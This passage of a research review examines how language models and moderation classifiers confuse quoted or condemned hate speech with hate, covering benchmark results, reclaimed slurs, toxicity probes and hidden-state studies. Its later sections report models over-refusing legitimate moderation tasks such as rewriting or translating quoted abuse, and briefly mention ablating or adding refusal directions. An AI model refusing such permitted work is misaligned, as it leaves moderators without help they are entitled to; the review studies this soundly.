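| Reclaimed slur | not hateful | 70.71% | 5.27% | 48.26% |
| Slur used in hatred | hateful | 5.18% | 38.97% | 18.03% |

Melis and colleagues were studying how the definition of hate speech in the prompt affects the labels, so each figure is an average over many prompts, and 93.75% is not Llama-3's error rate for any single prompt. Llama-3 did better without a definition. Over the seven HateCheck tests with misleading but innocent sentences, it erred on 47.59% when the prompt simply asked about hate speech, and on 67.18% when the prompt gave a long definition which added that hate can be implicit and work through irony, stereotypes or misinformation. Four of the definitions made an exception for attacks on a person's character or opinions, but none made an exception for quotation or rebuttal.

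Mistral was less likely than the other models to call a slur hateful. It wrongly labelled only 5.27% of reclaimed slurs as hateful, but it also missed 38.97% of the slurs used in hatred. It still separated the two kinds somewhat better than the others did. Its two error rates average 22%, compared with 33% for Flan-T5 and 38% for Llama-3, where guessing would give 50%.

All three models did worse on HateCheck's denouncements that quote hate speech than on those that refer to it directly, even though quotation marks ought to make a mention easier to recognise. Gligorić and colleagues found a similar gap with GPT-4, which flagged 28.57% of the hate-related replies with quotation marks and 7.23% of those without, although so few replies had quotation marks that the difference may be chance. They suggest that people quote word for word when the original is particularly severe. That can't explain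 the HateCheck result, because its hateful sentences are simple and much alike. It seems more likely that the models were reacting to the complete hateful sentence, which only the quoted version keeps intact.

Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) adapted the tests to Southeast Asian languages in *SEAHateCheck* and ran them on newer, stronger models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek. They kept a sentence only if three native speakers agreed on its label. The best model, o3, reached F1 scores (a combined measure of hits and false alarms, out of 100) between 80 and 89, depending on the language. But for the models as a group, scores were lowest on the two kinds of denouncement.

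Ng and colleagues then fine-tuned nine open models on up to 5,000 labelled social-media posts per language. This raised the scores on denouncements in several languages, but many remained below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so those models were systematically treating denouncements as hate. The fine-tuned models did much better on a second set of sentences, which a language model had written in a more colloquial style. Their F1 scores for counter-speech were roughly 70 to 90.

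A model built for moderation may do even better. In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) tested Llama Guard 3, a version of Llama 3.1 that Meta fine-tuned to recognise unsafe content, on a variant of HateCheck with sentences written by GPT-3.5. Averaged over the seven groups, 98% of the sentences that the 8B version flagged were hateful. It could hardly have reached that figure if it had flagged most of the denouncements, which make up two of the variant's 24 tests. Llama-3 8B, a closely related model, misclassified most of the denouncements in the original HateCheck when Melis and colleagues simply asked it for a label.

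Jin and colleagues found that the classifiers they tested struggled most with texts that expressed annoyance, disapproval, sadness or fear, and they warn that a post expressing anger about hate may itself be classified as hate. They also put seven group names into 333 otherwise identical sentences. All the classifiers gave higher scores when the group was gay people, Black people or Muslims, and lower scores when it was women or disabled people. ToxDect-roberta had the largest bias, although its developers had trained it specifically to reduce bias. The larger version of Llama Guard handled the group names better than the smaller one.

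Commercial services make similar mistakes. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five moderation services and found that they over-moderated counter-speech and reclaimed slurs but missed much implicit hate. The services often treated group names such as "black" as a sign of hate.

The gap remained in the models that Ng and colleagues tested, though training on the task narrows it. Stronger models have since replaced o3. The low scores are for a group of models, so o3 itself may have handled denouncements better than the rest.

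### Reclaimed slurs

Competent readers agree that "If you say 'I hate [GROUP],' then you are a bigot!" is not hate speech, but they agree much less about reclaimed slurs, even when they belong to the group the slur targets.

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied three slurs, one each against gay people, Black people and women. They selected 100 posts for each slur from a pool of about 12,000. They recruited 21 annotators through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and each annotator belonged to a community that had reclaimed the slur they annotated. Seven annotators also gave interviews.

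The annotators first imagined that the author belonged to the group and said whether the slur was reclaimed. If it was, they chose between a statement of pride and a sign of camaraderie among insiders, a distinction from Jeshion. They then judged whether the slur was derogatory, whom it was aimed at, and in what context it appeared, with options such as quotation, counter-speech, sarcasm and discussion of the slur. Finally, they said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech, once assuming the author was an insider and once assuming the author was an outsider.

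Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

| Question | Slur against gay people | Slur against women | Slur against Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the slur derogatory here? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| What kind of reclamation is it, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
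| Report it if the author is an insider? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Researchers usually want an alpha of about 0.80. All annotators agreed on the type of reclamation for only 3–7% of the posts, and in nearly all of those they agreed that the slur was not reclaimed. Merging pride and camaraderie into one answer raised full agreement to 11–13%. Alpha can be misleadingly low when almost everyone gives the same answer, because chance agreement is then also high. This may have lowered the −0.06, but it is unlikely to explain the whole table.

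The sample is small and unusual. Chance and colleagues gave the annotators no training and don't claim that AI researchers represent their communities. Their argument doesn't require a representative sample. Many projects assume that labels from members of the targeted group will be reliable, and a few insiders who disagree are enough to cast doubt on that assumption.

The interviews give some reasons for the disagreement. One trans interviewee did not feel entitled to reclaim the slur against gay people, which they associated with cisgender gay men. Others had grown up outside the United States, where the English slurs, or their local equivalents, had a different history. Annotators sometimes lacked information. One post referred to women by the slur and said they wanted "a lemonade moment". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, another thought it made no sense, and they labelled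 the context differently. Other lines were written without any context, and an interviewee said of them that "this could be nothing or hate speech".

To see which cues the annotators relied on, Chance and colleagues trained decision trees to predict the reporting decisions. The trees split most often on whether the author was an insider, partly because each post entered the data twice with only the author's assumed identity changed. It also mattered whether the slur seemed derogatory and whether the author applied it to himself or herself. Seeming derogatory mattered more than the author's identity for the slur against Black people, but less for the other two slurs.

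Annotators did not always excuse a slur when it was quoted. When the quoted word was the anti-Black slur, they tended to want to know who was quoting it before they judged it. This result is not statistically significant, but it fits Bolinger's exception for extremely potent slurs. A classifier that recognised every mention would still disagree with some of these annotators.

### What the text leaves out

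Chance and colleagues compared the annotators' judgements with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. For each slur they computed

d = average over posts of |share of annotators who would report the post − Perspective's score|

For the slur against Black people, Perspective's scores were closer to annotators' judgements when annotators assumed the writer was an outsider (d = 0.14) than when they assumed an insider (d = 0.42). Perspective gave no post with this slur a score below 0.40. For the slur against gay people, the two values were almost equal (0.30 for outsiders and 0.31 for insiders). For the slur against women, Perspective was slightly closer to the insider judgements (0.22 for outsiders and 0.18 for insiders).

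The figures for the slur against Black people also limit how accurate any classifier could be from the text alone. The scores are 0.42 away from one set of judgements and 0.14 away from the other, so the two sets differ by at least 0.28 per post on average. A classifier without information about the author has to give a post the same score in both cases. Even scores halfway between the two judgements would miss each by at least 0.14 on average. Improving the model's hidden states could not remove this error, because the input does not include who the author is.

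But some of Perspective's mistakes were avoidable. It gave a high score to a post about smoking twenty cigarettes at once, which used a British word for cigarettes that is a slur elsewhere. It also gave a high score to a post that imitated some self-styled Nazis by stringing slurs together, then condemned them for talking like that. A better classifier could have detected the condemnation from the text. Perspective's score for this post was 62 percentage points higher than the share of annotators who would report it, assuming an insider wrote it.

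*Policy Over Purpose* (November 2026) extends the comparison to language models, auditing four general-purpose models and four moderation systems on the same posts. None of the eight reliably matched the community's judgements, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Whether a system was built for moderation explained little of the variation in results. The paper concludes that correcting these failures takes contextual judgement, which definitions in the prompt cannot supply.

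Gligorić and colleagues had a different outcome with counter-speech, where better instructions removed most of the false alarms. The difference makes sense because a rebuttal usually contains words that show it is a rebuttal, so an instruction to look for them can help, while a post with a reclaimed slur may contain no sign of who wrote it. But part of the failure in the audit must come from the standard of comparison, because a system can't reliably agree with a community whose members agree with each other only slightly more than chance.

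Two earlier datasets focus on queer speakers. Dorn, Kezar and colleagues (2024) introduced QueerReclaimLex, a set of template sentences filled with reclaimed slurs, in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*. Chance and colleagues cite it as finding that classifiers too often flag group members' reclaimed slurs as harmful, and say that performance remained poor even with more reliable labels. The Reclaimed Hate Speech Dataset also tests how models treat speech by group members. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) calls such datasets essential.

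That paper is an entry in a 2026 competition to detect reclaimed slurs in posts about LGBTQ+ topics in several languages. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026), another entry, splits the task into a hierarchy of steps. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* also cites a result on pandemic-related hate speech in Spanish, where adding the conversation thread or information about the topic raised classifiers' F1 scores by up to 5.5 points. Such context may help with reclaimed slurs, since a friendly reply from another member of the group is evidence about how the first post was meant.

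A platform could go further and estimate each author's race or sexuality. Chance and colleagues oppose this because it would support surveillance of the people moderation should protect. Without these estimates, classifiers will make some errors that more training cannot fix.

### Agreement without offensive words

Suppose someone posts "[GROUP] should all be thrown out" and a second person replies "Finally, somebody with the guts to admit it". The reply endorses the post but contains no slur and does not name [GROUP]. A classifier that looks for offensive wording will miss the endorsement, and so will one that reads each comment separately.

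Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, built a dataset called ToxiChat. They took 2,000 Reddit threads and had two early chatbot models (DialoGPT and GPT-3) each add a reply to every thread. Crowd workers then judged whether each comment was offensive and whether it agreed or disagreed with each comment before it. 42% of human replies to offensive comments expressed agreement, compared with 13% of replies to safe comments. Baheti and colleagues suspect that people who object to an offensive comment usually don't reply. Both chatbots also agreed more often with offensive comments, at almost twice the rate for safe ones.

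DialoGPT's developers had tried to prevent offensive replies by removing threads with offensive phrases from its training data, which eliminated most offensive wording from the replies. Only six of DialoGPT's 179 offensive replies (3.35%) contained profanity, compared with 66.47% of the offensive comments by Reddit users. The other 173 insulted people in clean language or, in many cases, offended by agreeing with someone else.

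Agreement was also difficult to detect. The best classifier reached an F1 of 0.71 (out of 1) for offensive comments but only 0.53 for stance, the label for agreement. Measured against a careful annotator's labels for 40 threads, the crowd's combined labels reached an F1 of 0.91 for offensiveness and 0.94 for stance. The classifier was small by present standards, and a current one would presumably do much better. But it would still need the previous comment as input, since "Finally, somebody with the guts to admit it" could be a reply to either an offensive comment or a harmless one.

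### What a wrong label leaves open

A model might label "He called my sister a [SLUR], and it was a vile thing to say" as hateful for any of three reasons. Its hidden states may contain no information about the speaker's disapproval. They may contain that information, but the later computation that produces the label may not use it. Or the model may use it but apply a definition under which any repetition of a slur is hateful, a view close to Anderson and Lepore's "silentism".

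Some of the results make it less likely that the models lack a representation of the distinction. GPT-4 flagged far fewer rebuttals when the prompt included instructions for treating them, and Llama-3's error rate on misleading but innocent sentences was about 20 percentage points higher with a long definition of hate speech in the prompt than with none. Neither model's weights changed, so at least some of the errors came from the definition or from how the model applied it. Llama Guard's success is weaker evidence for this, because its extra training may have created a distinction that the original model lacked. When the text gives no clue to the author of a reclaimed slur, a wrong label reveals little about the model, because the text lacks the information the model would need to represent.

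Mistral refused so many prompts that Melis and colleagues had to restrict its output to the permitted labels. Some of its labels therefore come from prompts it would otherwise have refused.

A model could label a sentence correctly without working out who endorses what. In the HateCheck examples the speaker says "bigot" or "misguided", and a model could learn that such words usually appear in innocent sentences. It would then mislabel "Only a misguided bigot would let [GROUP] vote", which contains both words and is plainly hostile to [GROUP].

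The order of the prompt also matters for studying these effects inside the model. Gligorić and colleagues and Melis and colleagues put the definition before the text, so a new definition could have changed how the model processed the text as well as how it chose the label. In a typical chatbot, a definition placed after the text could not affect the hidden states on the text, so any change in the label would have to arise afterwards. A researcher could then check whether those unchanged hidden states already separate the rebuttals from the attacks.

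## What probes find about toxicity in hidden states

Researchers have trained many probes for toxicity, but usually to predict the score an automatic classifier gives a text, which is easier than telling a rebuttal from an attack. Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2025) did this in *Aligned Probing*, with over 100,000 probing runs on more than 20 models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters and most from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families.

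### Aligned probing step by step

Waldis and colleagues had each model write 25 continuations of each of 22,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings from the web. Perspective scored the prompts and continuations from 0 to 1 for general toxicity and for five narrower attributes: profanity, insults, sexually explicit language, attacks on identity, and threats.

At every layer, the researchers averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of the prompt and, separately, over all the tokens of the continuation:

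average h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

A linear probe then predicted a Perspective score from the average. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores (1 for perfect predictions, 0 for useless ones) for the four combinations of two sets of hidden states and two texts to score. Each figure is the highest correlation in any layer, averaged over the six attributes and six pre-trained models (models that have only learned to predict text).

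| Scenario | Hidden states from | Score to predict | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | prompt | prompt | 0.83 |
| Forward | continuation | prompt | 0.73 |
| Output | continuation | continuation | 0.72 |
| Backward | prompt | most toxic of the 25 continuations | 0.67 |

In the Backward scenario, the probe predicts the toxicity of text that the model has not yet written, but it could do fairly well by detecting the toxicity of the prompt alone, because toxic prompts tend to get toxic continuations. The most toxic of the 25 continuations scored 0.61 on average after a toxic prompt and 0.25 after a harmless one.

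The Forward result is more relevant to quotation because it shows that, while a model writes a continuation, its hidden states carry about as much information about the toxicity of the prompt as about that of the continuation. If the same holds when a chatbot calmly explains why a post breaks a forum's rules, a monitor that detects toxicity from the chatbot's hidden states could flag the explanation.

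In the Input scenario, the correlation peaked in the first third of the layers and then declined, and results varied more between runs in later layers. In the Forward scenario, the correlation took six layers to exceed 0.60, presumably because the model needs several layers to carry information from the prompt to later tokens.

### Words and context

Perspective's attributes depend on single words to different degrees. Waldis and colleagues measured this by scoring each word of a prompt separately and computing

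word sensitivity = (score of the most toxic word alone) − (score of the whole prompt)

If a swear word scores 0.9 alone and the prompt containing it scores 0.6, the sensitivity is 0.3. Average sensitivity was positive for general toxicity, profanity and sexually explicit language. It was around zero or negative for insults, identity attacks and threats, where the words together often sound worse than any one of them.

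The probes were better at predicting the attributes that depend on single words. Correlations for sexually explicit language also peaked in lower layers than those for attacks on identity, which peaked around layer 7. One would expect this pattern if much of the probes' success came from vocabulary. But the weaker result for threats could also be because threats were rare in the data (the average threat score was 0.04, against 0.19 for general toxicity), which gave the probes fewer examples to learn from.

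Still, the probes could predict the context-dependent attributes to some extent, which would take more than a list of bad words. Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, improved the predictions of prompt toxicity most for threats and insults. So the hidden states probably contain more than a count of offensive words. But "context" here means how words combine, and a quotation can preserve the whole combination. If a witness repeats "I will find you and kill you", a probe could classify the sentence as a threat without detecting that the witness is threatening nobody.

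### What the labels and the averages leave out

Perspective's scores are a poor standard for this distinction, since Perspective flagged a fifth of the counter-speech that Gligorić and colleagues tested. If it gives a rebuttal and an attack the same score, a probe that predicts its scores perfectly will too, and a probe that distinguished them would look worse. Waldis and colleagues give as an example of an insult a prompt that begins "Incredibly racist and stupid man", which sounds like somebody condemning a racist. Because the prompts are the beginnings of sentences, some will break off before the speaker's attitude becomes clear. "He called my sister a [SLUR]" could continue with a condemnation or a joke.

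Quotation may account for only a small part of these scores in ordinary data. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) found that replies opposing hate had high toxicity scores. Deleting quoted text and replacing slurs with "person" barely changed the average scores, which suggests that many people who answer hate are rude themselves. This correction would have missed hateful claims repeated without quotation marks, as in most of Gligorić and colleagues' examples. But if mentions are this rare, a probe trained on ordinary comments has few examples from which to learn how they differ from uses.

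Averaging over tokens can also weaken or cancel the endorsement signal. In "He called my sister a [SLUR], and it was a vile thing to say", only the last 4 of the 14 words can reflect the condemnation. If the signal is −1 on those four words and 0 on the rest, the average is about −0.29, although the signal on the last word is still −1. An exchange between two people could be harder to interpret. If half the text is an insult with a signal of +1 and the other half is an objection with a signal of −1, the average is 0, the same as for neutral text such as a recipe.

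Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, compared averaged hidden states with last-token states on a related distinction, between rhetorical and genuine questions. A rhetorical question such as "Who would ever agree with this?" looks like a request for information but expresses the speaker's view. In early layers of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, differences of means from averaged and last-token states separated the two kinds of question about equally well, with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.65. In deeper layers the last token was generally better, at about 0.8. Averages gave especially unstable results on Reddit comments, where the question is part of a longer paragraph, and Yao and colleagues suggest that averaging dilutes the signal. An averaged probe for toxicity could miss a speaker's disapproval for the same reason.

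Waldis and colleagues used control tasks to check that their probes weren't memorising the data, but a probe that detects only offensive wording would also pass that check.

The behaviour of instruction-tuned models varied across four instructions for continuing a text, but the Input correlation changed by only about 0.001. These instructions were almost identical, so the result doesn't show whether the hidden states would contain more about the speaker's attitude if the model had to moderate the text instead of continuing it.

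Other probes share these limits. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) averages hidden states over up to 64 generated tokens and takes its labels from a toxicity classifier, with a threshold of 0.5. Researchers have also used a toxicity probe to choose which model weights to edit, so any distinction the probe misses can also be missed by the edit.

### Do models need to detect toxicity to avoid it?

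Waldis and colleagues compared pre-trained models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that less toxic models encoded more about the prompt's toxicity. For toxic prompts, the correlation between a model's output toxicity and the strength of its Forward signal reached −0.89. Less toxic models also encoded less about their upcoming output, with a correlation of 0.71 in the Backward scenario.

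Comparing attributes within the pre-trained models seems to show the opposite. The models produced more of the kinds of toxicity that they encoded more strongly, with a correlation of up to 0.81. Both results can be true, since swear words are easy to detect and to repeat, regardless of how the models otherwise differ.

The −0.89 correlation may largely reflect a difference between instruction-tuned and pre-trained models. Instruction-tuned models were far less toxic after toxic prompts (0.33, against 0.62 for pre-trained models) and also encoded more about the prompt. Refusals could contribute as well. If a model refuses to continue toxic prompts but continues harmless ones, its output will be clean, and a probe can tell whether the prompt was toxic by detecting a refusal in the output. Waldis and colleagues noticed that instruction-tuned models often write phrases such as "as a helpful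 assistant". Removing the outputs most likely to contain such phrases raised the toxicity scores slightly, though they stayed below those of pre-trained models. That check measured the models' behaviour, so it does not show how much refusals helped the probes.

To test for a causal link, Waldis and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in the pre-trained OLMo model, from layer 2 to layer 10, where the toxicity signal was strong. Output toxicity rose by an average of 2.0 points on a 100-point scale, and by 6.2 points when they skipped layer 7. Profanity rose by as much as 16.0 points, while threats rose only slightly. They conclude that information about toxic input helps a model write less toxic text.

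But skipping a layer removes everything the layer adds to the hidden state, including anything that helps with grammar or staying on topic. It also leaves in place the toxicity information that earlier layers added. Ablating the probe's own direction would be a more specific test, as would skipping later layers with a weaker toxicity signal for comparison. The experiment does suggest that early layers help restrain profanity, but it gives little reason to think the model uses a signal for endorsement, since the effect was strongest where single words matter most.

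### When preference training removes the signal

One case study goes against the idea that less toxic models encode more information about toxicity. It used versions of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Aya-23 that other researchers had detoxified with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one output over another in each pair. DPO reduced the toxicity of outputs after toxic prompts from 0.63 to 0.33 in Llama-2, from 0.63 to 0.29 in Llama-3, and from 0.37 to 0.18 in Aya-23.

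These models became less toxic, but they also encoded less about toxicity. The probes became worse at predicting it in all four scenarios and at all layers, particularly the upper ones. Ordinary instruction tuning made Llama-2 even less toxic (0.21), but instruction-tuned models generally encoded more about the prompt. A low toxicity score therefore does not show whether a model still represents the hostility of what it reads.

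The detoxified models encoded less about the number of words in the prompt as well as less about toxicity, so the training had disturbed their hidden states more generally. A linear probe's weaker performance does not prove that the information is gone, because the model may hold it in a form the probe cannot detect.

If the detoxified models have lost information about toxicity, they might be worse at moderation, since a moderator has to recognise abuse to judge it. Waldis and colleagues call for broader tests of which abilities detoxification removes. They did not test whether these models could still distinguish an insult from a complaint about it.

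### Negation as a partial test

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) reverses claims while keeping most of the words the same. Its method, PA-CCS, builds on Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find a direction for truth without using labels.

CCS adds "Yes" to one copy of a statement and "No" to another. In chatbot-style models, Sadiekh and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token of each copy and train a probe to minimise

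loss = (p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

where p_yes and p_no are the probe's outputs for the two copies. The first term makes them add up to 1, and the second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. The training never reveals which statements are harmful.

PA-CCS applies this probe to pairs such as "[GROUP] are inferior" and "[GROUP] are not inferior". In its negation dataset of 625 pairs, 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones contain "not", so the word alone barely helps to tell them apart, and a probe has to combine it with the rest of the sentence. A second dataset has 622 pairs. Some use negation, and others use a freely worded alternative, such as pairing the claim that [GROUP] are too emotional to lead with the claim that they lead well in many fields.

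Sadiekh and colleagues tested a probe on 16 models. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, it separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of the layers, compared with only 1.6% of the layers in smaller models. The probe generally did better on fine-tuned models than on their base versions.

The researchers also measured how often the probe treated both members of a pair alike:

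contradiction index = p_yes(safe) × p_yes(harmful) + p_no(safe) × p_no(harmful)

When p_no is 1 minus p_yes, a p_yes of 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one gives an index of about 0.20. Values of 0.85 and 0.88 give an index of about 0.77.

As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with "ttt", giving sentences such as "[GROUP] are ttt inferior". In the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by 0.322 on average, while switching between the two original datasets changed it by 0.073. If the probe had relied only on the group's name and the word "inferior", removing "not" should have made little difference. Nonsense words may disturb a model for other reasons, but other random tokens gave similar results, especially in larger models.

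Even so, the separation was modest. The median contradiction index among results with at least 75% accuracy was 0.41, compared with 0.5 for a probe that always outputs 0.5.

The copies ending in "No" come closest to counter-speech. "[GROUP] are inferior. No" repeats a hateful claim and rejects it, while "[GROUP] are inferior. Yes" endorses it. However, Sadiekh and colleagues interpret the probe's output as the model's own belief, not the writer's attitude. Because the training itself separates the "Yes" and "No" copies, a difference between them would be weak evidence that the model represents endorsement.

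Negation, like mention, can let a speaker repeat hostile words without endorsing the claim. But someone who says "[GROUP] are not inferior" is using every word to make an assertion, whereas a witness who reports "he said [GROUP] are inferior" takes no position. Negation also doesn't make slurs harmless. "She's not a [SLUR], she's one of the decent ones" denies that the word fits one woman but still insults everyone else it targets. A probe that had learned to treat "not" as a sign of safety would probably classify that sentence as safe.

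### The nearest direct tests

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a probe trained on matched examples of used and mentioned slurs, or one trained to detect whether the speaker of an offensive sentence endorses it. The closest results are about harmful requests.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, collected 450 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair are on the same topic, but one asks for something harmful and the other for legitimate work such as analysis, research or moderation. For five models, Schwarz computed the difference of means between 100 harmful requests and 100 everyday instructions, two sets that differ in topic as well as harmfulness.

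The resulting directions had an AUC between 0.996 and 0.999 on other broad collections, but only between 0.701 and 0.860 on the main set of 70 matched pairs. With thresholds chosen to catch about 95% of harmful requests, the probes also blocked between 69% and 99% of the legitimate ones. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests.

The harmful member scored higher in 83–93% of the pairs, so the directions contained some information about a request's purpose. But scores varied from pair to pair, so no single threshold worked well. When Schwarz trained new probes on the matched pairs in three of the models, the AUC on held-out pairs rose to 0.980–0.995. However, a classifier using only words and two-word phrases reached 0.955 with matched training, and a separate analysis found no measurable advantage for hidden states over text alone. The pairs evidently contained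 clues to purpose in their wording, so the high scores don't show that the models represent purpose itself.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests read "only partly" beyond words. The probes clearly beat word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set, much of this advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Wang and colleagues plotted hidden states along their main axes of variation and found malicious prompts close to harmless rewrites with the same structure. Such a plot shows only the largest differences, so a smaller difference that marks harm could still exist.

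Two studies come closer to testing hostile language about groups. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) put words such as "immigrant" and "minority" into neutral, harmful and positive sentences, and the importance scores on those words changed with the sentence. This illustration used only a handful of words, none of them slurs. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) compared toxic with benign statements about minority groups, which is a fairer contrast than comparing insults with recipes because both sets of statements name the groups. Ablating the difference of means stopped the model from refusing outright, but the model still did not write toxic text. The researchers concluded that they had not found a valid direction for toxicity.

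There is some evidence that models keep track of who is speaking. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the present speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. Representing contempt in a similar way would help a model handle a moderator's report of abuse, although the quoted abuse falls within the moderator's own turn, which makes the boundary between the two speakers less obvious. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) tests whether a fixed truth probe registers a claim of election fraud as true when the model speaks as a conservative and as untrue when it speaks as a liberal. Such a result would suggest that the probe follows the commitments of the speaker the model is imitating, which is close to endorsement.

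Research on rhetorical questions gives a reason for caution about any such probe. Yao and colleagues trained probes to detect these questions on one dataset and tested them on another, where the AUC was still around 0.7 to 0.8. Yet probes trained on different datasets often shared fewer than a fifth of their top-ranked examples. Some probes responded to a stance developed over a long argument, others to the grammar of a short question. A probe for endorsement could likewise work on both court testimony and forum posts while detecting formal reporting verbs in the testimony and angry adjectives in the posts.

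Suitable data already exist, but they are spread across several datasets. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) points to FactBank, which marks whether the author or somebody else presents an event as a fact, and CommitmentBank, which rates how committed a speaker is to the truth of a subordinate clause. Neither collection is about offensive language. *HateCheck* supplies harmless sentences that differ from hateful ones by as few words as possible. *Policy Over Purpose* has separate categories for reclaimed slurs, derogatory slurs, quotation, counter-speech and discussion of the slur, but community members agreed so little about the posts it audits that the labels would be very noisy training data for a probe. A researcher could train a probe for commitment on CommitmentBank and test it on HateCheck's denouncements. If the probe detected that the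 speaker rejects the quoted hatred, it could not have learned to do so from abusive vocabulary.

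## Harm, refusal and task when a model is asked to work on hostile text

When a moderator asks a chatbot to translate "Get off this bus, you [SLUR]", the right reply is a translation. A model that refuses may have classified the insult as the moderator's own words, or it may have classified it as a quotation and refused anyway. The refusal looks the same in both cases, so researchers have examined hidden states to find out which is more likely.

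### How often models refuse

Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave nine models about 47,000 offensive English texts and asked them to "detoxify" each one while preserving its meaning. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5% across models and text collections. These rates include replies that rewrote the text but added moral advice, so outright refusals were rarer.

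The models tended to refuse the texts that a toxicity classifier scored highest. Only about 20% of the refused texts in one collection contained swear words, compared with 50–60% in the other two. Im and colleagues conclude that hostile meaning matters more than swearing. That is plausible, but the classifier's score depends partly on vocabulary, and these percentages need to be compared with the percentage of texts containing swear words among those the models agreed to rewrite. Refusals also varied with the target. The share of texts about nationality was 1.63 times as high among the refusals as in the data overall, and the ratio was 1.49 for religion but only 0.81 for gender and sex.

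Im and colleagues count all these refusals as mistakes, which is debatable. A rewrite of "No [SLUR]s should be allowed to vote" that preserves its meaning, such as "[GROUP] should not be allowed to vote", still expresses contempt in polite words, so a model might reasonably decline to write it.

Models seem to refuse requests for counter-speech far less often. *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025) had several models write replies to hate speech. Only a model from Cohere refused, for at most 0.9% of one dataset, and explicit slurs against women were especially likely to prompt a refusal. The two refusal rates aren't strictly comparable, because this study searched for stock refusal phrases and did not count moralising. Still, the gap suggests that refusal depends on what the user wants done with a hostile text as well as on the text itself.

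The usual tests of over-refusal do not examine how models handle quoted abuse. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe prompts that resemble them. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B refused 4.22% of the safe prompts and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.44%. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists results for 81 models and marks the test as saturated. But typical safe prompts, such as the question about killing a Python process, contain no quotations, so a good score is weak evidence that a model handles quoted abuse well.

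A good score on one such test does not guarantee a good score on another. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* compared XSTest with OR-Bench, a much larger collection of generated prompts, and found that some models looked well calibrated on one but over-refused heavily on the other. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener and Brkić (2026) found that 19 leading models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same biology prompts, though some of those prompts were risky enough to justify caution.

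### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

After the user's last word, a chatbot's software adds a few tokens to the prompt that close the user's turn and open the model's. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) read the hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt. By either point, the model has processed the whole instruction, so the hidden states there can reflect all of it.

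The researchers first located two clusters of hidden states, one for harmful instructions that the model refused and one for harmless instructions that it accepted. They then checked which cluster was closer to the cases where the model had made a mistake.

| Instruction | At the last token of the instruction | At the last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, but the model refused | closer to harmless and accepted | closer to harmful and refused |
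| Harmful, but the model accepted | closer to harmful and refused | closer to harmless and accepted |

The hidden states cluster by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by what the model is about to do at the end of the prompt. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also examined the neighbouring tokens and found that only the last token of the instruction showed the harmfulness pattern for both kinds of mistake in every model tested (versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2).

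This is the basis for the claim that a model may judge a request harmless and still refuse it. "Judge" here means only that the hidden state is closer to one cluster than to the other. Used as a classifier, the same measure identified wrongly refused harmless prompts better than Llama Guard 3, a moderation model.

The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation for the pattern at the end of the prompt. The hidden states there might still track harmfulness, and the model might refuse harmless requests because it mistakes them for harmful ones. They used steering to try to rule this out.

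### Asking the steered model about harm

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the mean activation for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones at the last instruction token. They took a refusal direction from the last token of the prompt. In Llama 2 the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request made the models refuse it, so refusals alone could not show that the directions had different effects.

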